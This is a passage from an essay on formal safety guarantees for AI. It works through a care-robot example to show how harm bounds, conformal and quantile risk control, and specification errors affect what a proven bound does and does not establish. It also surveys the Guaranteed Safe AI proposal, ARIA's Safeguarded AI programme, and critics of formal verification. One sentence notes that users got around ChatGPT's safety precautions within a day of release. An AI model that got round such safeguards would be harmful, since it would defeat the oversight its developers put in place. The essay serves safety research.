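Kotte also derives the minimum a system must withhold. Let μ be the mean error without any withholding and M the largest possible error. If μ exceeds the target α, the system has to withhold at least a fraction (μ − α)/(M − α) of its answers, however good its scores are. A model with 72 billion parameters had a mean error of 0.24 on names in news text, so it had to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to meet a target of 0.10. The formula also applies to the robot that bruises on half its attempts. On the second list its mean error is 0.3 and its largest is 0.6,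 so to reach 0.2 it must refuse at least a quarter of its lifts. On the first list its mean error is 0.18, so it needn't refuse any.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that methods that delete doubtful claims from an answer often leave it incomplete or unhelpful, and proposes making the model more likely to produce reliable answers instead.

The guarantee often failed when calibration and testing used different datasets. Kotte tested 16 such combinations where the mean error exceeded the target, and the released answers missed the target in 14. A method that keeps adjusting the threshold from feedback missed it just as often. As printed, however, its update lowers the threshold after a bad answer, which releases more answers instead of fewer, so this failure is weaker evidence than the first. Kotte points out that such updates keep the long-run average error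 near the target as a matter of algebra, but that this doesn't guarantee anything about a finite set of released answers.

### Quantiles and tails

Mean harm can be low even when the worst outcomes are terrible, so some researchers bound quantiles instead. The 95% quantile of harm is the lowest level that at least 95% of outcomes don't exceed. In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) derive bounds on quantiles from the observed losses, sorted by size.

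Ranking outcomes by severity can be enough to get a bound. Suppose the worst outcome in 59 independent test lifts was a bump. If more than 5% of all lifts ended in something worse, the chance of seeing nothing worse than a bump in 59 lifts would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So the designers can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of lifts end in a bump or something milder. Both care robot teams would accept this statement without having to assign any membership degrees.

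But a quantile bound ignores how bad the remaining cases are. Suppose that of 100 lifts, 90 involve no contact, six end in a bump and four in a fracture. The 95% quantile is a bump, and it would still be a bump if the four fractures were deaths. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, therefore prefer the average of the worst cases. For the worst ten lifts, that average is 0.50 on the first list and 0.64 on the second, so the result again depends on the scale. Designers who have only a ranking can instead bound several quantiles, for example by also guaranteeing that at least 99.9% of lifts end in something milder than a fracture.

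*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) treats the mean, single quantiles and averages of the worst cases as one family, since each is a weighted average of quantiles. It argues that earlier bounds for the whole family tend to overestimate the risk, which makes the system more cautious than it needs to be.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on toxic language by generating 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts with the 2023 language model LLaMA 2 7B. They used an existing toxicity model in place of human raters, and a deliberately biased version of it as the automatic scorer that filtered the responses. The method chose the filter's cutoff so that, with 95% confidence, the average toxicity rating of the worst cases stayed below a target. It met targets from 0.15 to 0.35 on prompts it hadn't used for calibration. Because the ratings and the filter scores came from versions of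 the same model, the experiment tests the statistics more than it tests agreement with people. Their main theorem holds only in the limit of many prompts, and only if later prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts.

The filter compares automatic scores with a cutoff, so it needs only their ranking. The method also averages the human ratings of the worst cases, so the gaps between those ratings must be meaningful. Chen and colleagues note that automatic scores often have no interpretable scale, and that a toxicity score of 0.85 might be unacceptable at work but acceptable in historical research. They suggest replacing each automatic score with the lowest target at which the filter would accept the response. A new score of 0.2 would then correspond to a definite level of human-rated risk, on whatever scale the human ratings use.

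## What someone relying on the theorem may conclude

Suppose the care robot's designers have proved that its harm degree stays below 0.2. A care home manager is deciding whether to use the robot, a regulator is comparing it with a competitor's robot, and an insurer has to set a premium. They may want to draw different conclusions from the result, most of which the theorem alone does not support.

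### From a bound to a decision

| Conclusion | What it needs besides the theorem |
|---|---|
| Nothing the robot does is as clearly harmful as a bruise. | A ranking, with a bruise at or above the threshold |
| A robot bounded at 0.1 has a tighter guarantee than one bounded at 0.2. | A ranking, and the same membership function for both |
| Lowering a bound from 0.3 to 0.2 is worth as much as lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1. | Meaningful differences, and evidence that equal differences have equal value |
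| A robot bounded at 0.1 is half as harmful as one bounded at 0.2. | Meaningful ratios, and evidence of what each robot actually does |
| The robot's benefits outweigh its harms. | A common unit for harm and benefit |
| A million users suffer a certain total harm. | An amount of harm that adds up, and the frequency of each outcome |

The manager wants to know whether the robot will bruise anyone. On the first list a bruise has degree 0.36, so in the model the robot never causes one. The exact degree doesn't matter to the manager as long as it is at least 0.2.

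The regulator has to be more careful. Suppose the competitor proves "harm degree stays below 0.3" using the second list. The competitor has the tighter guarantee despite the larger number, because a bound of 0.3 on the second list allows only "no contact" and "startle", while a bound of 0.2 on the first list also allows bumps.

Even with a shared list, you can't tell from two bounds which robot does less harm. Robot E, bounded at 0.1 on the first list, might startle the person on every lift. Robot F, bounded at 0.2, might bump someone once in ten thousand lifts and otherwise make no contact. Many people would prefer F. A bound can also be loose because of how the designers proved it. If they can't predict how a person will move, they have to allow for more movements than anyone really makes, and the proved bound may be higher than any harm the robot does.

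If the regulator rewarded designers equally for every 0.1 they took off a bound, it would reward some reductions that rule out no further outcomes. On the first list, no outcome has a degree between 0.2 and 0.3, so lowering the bound from 0.3 to 0.2 rules out nothing new, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 rules out bumps. With a continuous range of outcomes and an interval scale, the two reductions would be equal steps in how fully "harmful" applies, but the regulator would still have to find out whether people value them equally.

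For a similar reason, someone relying on the theorem cannot conclude that a robot with a bound of 0.1 is half as harmful as one with a bound of 0.2. On the first list, the worst outcomes these bounds allow are a startle and a bump, and their degrees differ by a factor of four. Even if the degrees differed by a factor of two, that would not mean that one robot does half as much injury as the other.

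To weigh harm against benefit, the manager needs to know how much harm people would accept for a given benefit. The robot might let someone get up when they like, without waiting for a carer. The manager could ask how many bumps a year that person would accept in exchange for getting up an hour earlier. This would be more useful than subtracting a bump's 0.16 degree of "harmful" from a 0.7 degree of "beneficial", which would only combine how well two words apply. Disability weights support calculations about treatments because they express health losses in years of healthy life.

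The insurer needs frequencies and costs. At four lifts a day, a million users make 1.46 billion lifts a year. If one lift in ten thousand ends in a bump, and one bump in a thousand leads to a claim of £500, there will be about 146 claims, costing £73,000. None of these figures follows from the theorem. Multiplying the 146,000 bumps by 0.16 would give 23,360, which doesn't measure anything the insurer pays for. The theorem is still valuable to the insurer because, if it holds for the real robot, there will be no claims for bruises or fractures.

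### Premises outside the proof

Even the manager's conclusion, which needs only a ranking, depends on premises that the designers can't prove by checking the model. The membership function must place harmful outcomes above the threshold, and the people affected must find the outcomes below it acceptable. The model must also cover everything that can happen and describe the robot the care home buys.

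What counts as acceptable depends partly on who chooses. The designers may think a bump is trivial, while someone who has broken a hip may be frightened by every knock. The proof is the same whichever of them sets the threshold. Ammann treats this as an open problem in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme on mathematical guarantees. Specifications contain choices about acceptable risk, and Ammann wants ways for the people affected to deliberate about those choices, including when their preferences are only partly known.

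Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a model is safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions. A model of the care robot could correctly predict 9,999 of 10,000 lifts and miss the one in which the person grabs the arm.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple way to allow for such errors. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose each lift is a step and ε is one in a million. Over a year of 1,460 lifts, the guarantee then holds for any one user with probability at least 99.85%. Among a million users, the insurer should expect the model to go wrong for up to about 1,460 a year on average, though not all of them will be hurt. The designers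 have to estimate ε from evidence about the real world.

The designers can make ε smaller by making the model less specific. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees, which can be right without giving the exact temperature. The care robot's model could similarly allow the person to push in any direction with any force up to some limit. This makes a missed case less likely, but may also raise the bound the designers can prove. For learned models, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes measuring the error that simplification introduces and detecting when an agent departs from its specification.

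### One misranked outcome

Suppose the robot can leave someone hanging in the sling while it makes the bed. The designers gave this outcome a degree of 0.1, between a startle and a bump, because nothing hits the person. But a frail person who hangs there for two hours may develop a pressure sore, which most people would call a clearer case of harm than a bruise. The theorem is still true because 0.1 is below 0.2, so a robot with a correct proof can cause the kind of injury the manager wanted to rule out.

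Let R be the set of outcomes the robot can reach, C the set of outcomes with a degree below 0.2, and H the set of outcomes that people would judge at least as clearly harmful as a bruise. The designers prove that R lies inside C. The manager wants to conclude that R and H have no outcome in common, which would follow if C and H had none in common. But the long wait in the sling belongs to all three sets, and that one outcome is enough to make the manager's conclusion false, though the theorem is still true.

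Most errors in the ranking matter less. If the designers put a startle above a bump but keep both below 0.2, the manager's conclusion is unaffected. If they rank a harmless outcome too high, that error may lead them to reject a safe robot, but not to approve a dangerous one. An error about an outcome the robot can't reach makes no difference. Reviewers should therefore look for reachable outcomes whose degrees are too low. They could describe the reachable outcomes to people who haven't seen the degrees and ask whether any is as clearly harmful as a bruise.

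A rare error in ranking outcomes can still be a large risk. Suppose the designers have misranked only one outcome in ten thousand. A robot that follows a fixed routine may never cause that outcome, but one that searches for the quickest morning routine within the limit may cause it every day, because making the bed during the lift saves time and the specification allows it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn more generally that a stand-in for "harm" may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimises against the stand-in. A system that plans well may therefore need a very accurate specification.

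Designers also have to decide how to treat outcomes they never ranked. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) proves guarantees for classifiers that screen a language model's inputs or outputs for harm. Categories of harm missing from the examples used to build its specification, such as privacy violations, get no certificate. This limitation is safe because nobody receives a false assurance. The care robot's designers could similarly give every unlisted outcome a degree of 1, so that they have to prove the robot can't cause it. If they gave unlisted outcomes a degree of 0, they could make the theorem easier to prove by listing fewer harms.

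### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was a position paper by 17 researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argued that testing can't provide strong guarantees for dangerous AI systems, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, for example, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The researchers proposed a combination of three components:

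- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

One of the paper's eight examples of possible uses is household robots, whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". The example doesn't define harm. Elsewhere, Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate because people disagree about edge cases.

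The proposal formally defines a specification as a function that gives each pair of a policy and a world model a number from 0 to 1. The definition leaves open what the number measures, so a reader who sees only "0.2" can't tell whether it is a membership degree or a probability. "The probability of a bruise is at most 0.2" allows a bruise on one lift in five, whereas "harm degree stays below 0.2" allows a bump on every lift but, on the first list, no bruises. Martinez Suñe, replying to a critic of the proposal, stresses that a specification may bound the probability of harmful outcomes and needn't rule out all failures.

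An appendix to the paper suggests defining harm in terms of causes and utilities. An event harms someone if it leads to an outcome worse than a default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the default has utility 0.9, a lift without contact also has utility 0.9, and a bump has utility 0.7. Under this definition, if the robot bumps someone when a slower lift would have avoided contact, it has harmed them.

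The utilities run from 0 to 1, but this definition uses only their order, so squaring all of them, including the default, would change no verdict. The choice of default is still vague, however. If the default is a lift by a busy human carer, which often ends in a bump, its utility might be 0.7, and the robot's bump would no longer count as harm. With the default at 0.9, even the brush of a sleeve counts fully as harm if its utility is 0.899 and the robot could have avoided it. Dalrymple and colleagues regard the definition as only a starting point.

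Max Tegmark, a co-author of the paper, argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as selling a drug without them is. If such a law accepted any harm degree below 0.2, a robot that bruises people could pass, because squaring the degrees in the first list lowers a bruise from 0.36 to about 0.13. The regulator would also have to specify the membership function or, more simply, a reference case.

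### The programme in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has run the Safeguarded AI programme since mid-2024. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), it dropped its plan to develop specialised AI systems because general ones were improving faster than Dalrymple, then its director, had expected. Ammann, the current director, reports that £18 million went into tools for modelling and proof instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027 and is focusing first on cybersecurity.

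One project it funds is Keystone. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), its researchers aim to prove that the software that runs language models computes what it should, despite the shortcuts that make it fast. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends formal verification for properties such as which files a process may read, and acknowledges that it can't remove every risk. These are sensible places to start, partly because whether a process can read a file is seldom a matter of degree. Success would be good evidence that AI can help prove large systems correct, but weak evidence that anyone can specify "harmful". The programme still includes work on graded logic, as ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active project on quantitative predicate logic for verified machine learning.

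As AI makes proofs easier to produce, the other premises matter more. Ammann writes that trust then rests mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and check. The programme is therefore also developing ways to find edge cases and hidden assumptions. Such a search might have found the long wait in the sling.

### Disputes about specifying harm

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats that matter most involve bodies, minds and societies that nobody can model precisely. In Dickson's example, engineers verified that the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars would run as designed, but they didn't prove that the landing would succeed. To prove that a DNA sequence is safe, Dickson argues, one would have to "fully specify what counts as 'harm'".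 Misinformation is harder still, because a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people.

A commenter replied that Dickson was attacking a straw man, since the proposals address narrower questions, such as whether a machine can synthesise certain known pathogens. Ammann similarly argues that a specification can list the states a system must not enter in one particular setting, without trying to capture everything people value. Ammann accepts that this is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Power grids and supply chains are more promising.

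The DNA example also shows how a narrow specification can leave out a harm. Ammann suggests checking whether any protein of a virus could help it enter a human cell. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which is an error on the safe side. But Dickson points out that a sequence can also do harm if someone inserts it directly into a cell's DNA with a gene-editing tool. Even a correct proof that a sequence passes the viral entry check would therefore not show that the sequence is harmless.

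Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, separates the two tasks in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesis machine makes nothing else, so it wouldn't need a definition of harm. If the board listed a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine could make it and the proof would still be valid.

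In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model, a specification and a verifier do not solve the original problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. In a later comment, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates discuss only well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but appeal to the dangers of advanced AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary.

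The second complaint seems fair to me when applied to claims about AI in general, since "harmful" is manageable in one setting but not across all of them. The first complaint is weaker, because moving a problem can help if more people can then work on it. A nurse can look at a list of five outcomes and notice that a long wait in the sling is missing or ranked too low, which no nurse could do by inspecting the robot's control software. But nurses can only check the list if the designers publish it.

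### What a certificate should state

A certificate for the care robot could fit on one page. The entries below are invented, apart from the degrees and assumptions used earlier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Membership function | No contact 0, startle 0.04, bump 0.16, bruise 0.36, fracture 1; any unlisted outcome 1 |
| Elicitation method | 40 residents and carers compared gaps between outcomes; individual answers put a bump between 0.14 and 0.17 |
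| Reference case | A blue mark two centimetres across on the forearm that fades within a week |
| Connectives | None for a single outcome; the minimum for "always not harmful", with "not" as 1 − x |
| Assumptions | The person doesn't pull away during the lift; the arm, sensors and software are the versions in the model |
| Bound | Every outcome in the model has a harm degree below 0.2, so it is milder than the reference case |

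The designers should report how they elicited the membership degrees, whose answers they used and how far individuals disagreed. The method matters because direct ratings might have given a bump a degree above 0.2. If the designers also collected such ratings, they should report them.

The entry for connectives matters when the designers make a claim about a whole run or a compound phrase. Without it, two manufacturers could both promise "always not harmful" to degree at least 0.8 but allow very different numbers of bumps.

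Somebody should be able to check the assumptions. A carer can see whether a person is likely to pull away, and a monitor on the robot can detect a force outside the model's limits. The certificate should specify what happens when an assumption fails, for example that the robot lowers the person slowly and calls for help. The designers also need evidence that the proof is about this machine. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication to link a proof to a particular system, but the hardware must also be protected from tampering.

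The manager and the residents will probably need only this sentence: "If you don't pull away, nothing this robot does in our model is as clearly harmful as a small bruise that fades within a week." The insurer will want estimates of how often bumps happen and how often the model fails, and the regulator will want a separate limit on severity. The designers should report each of these figures on its own line, with its units and evidence.
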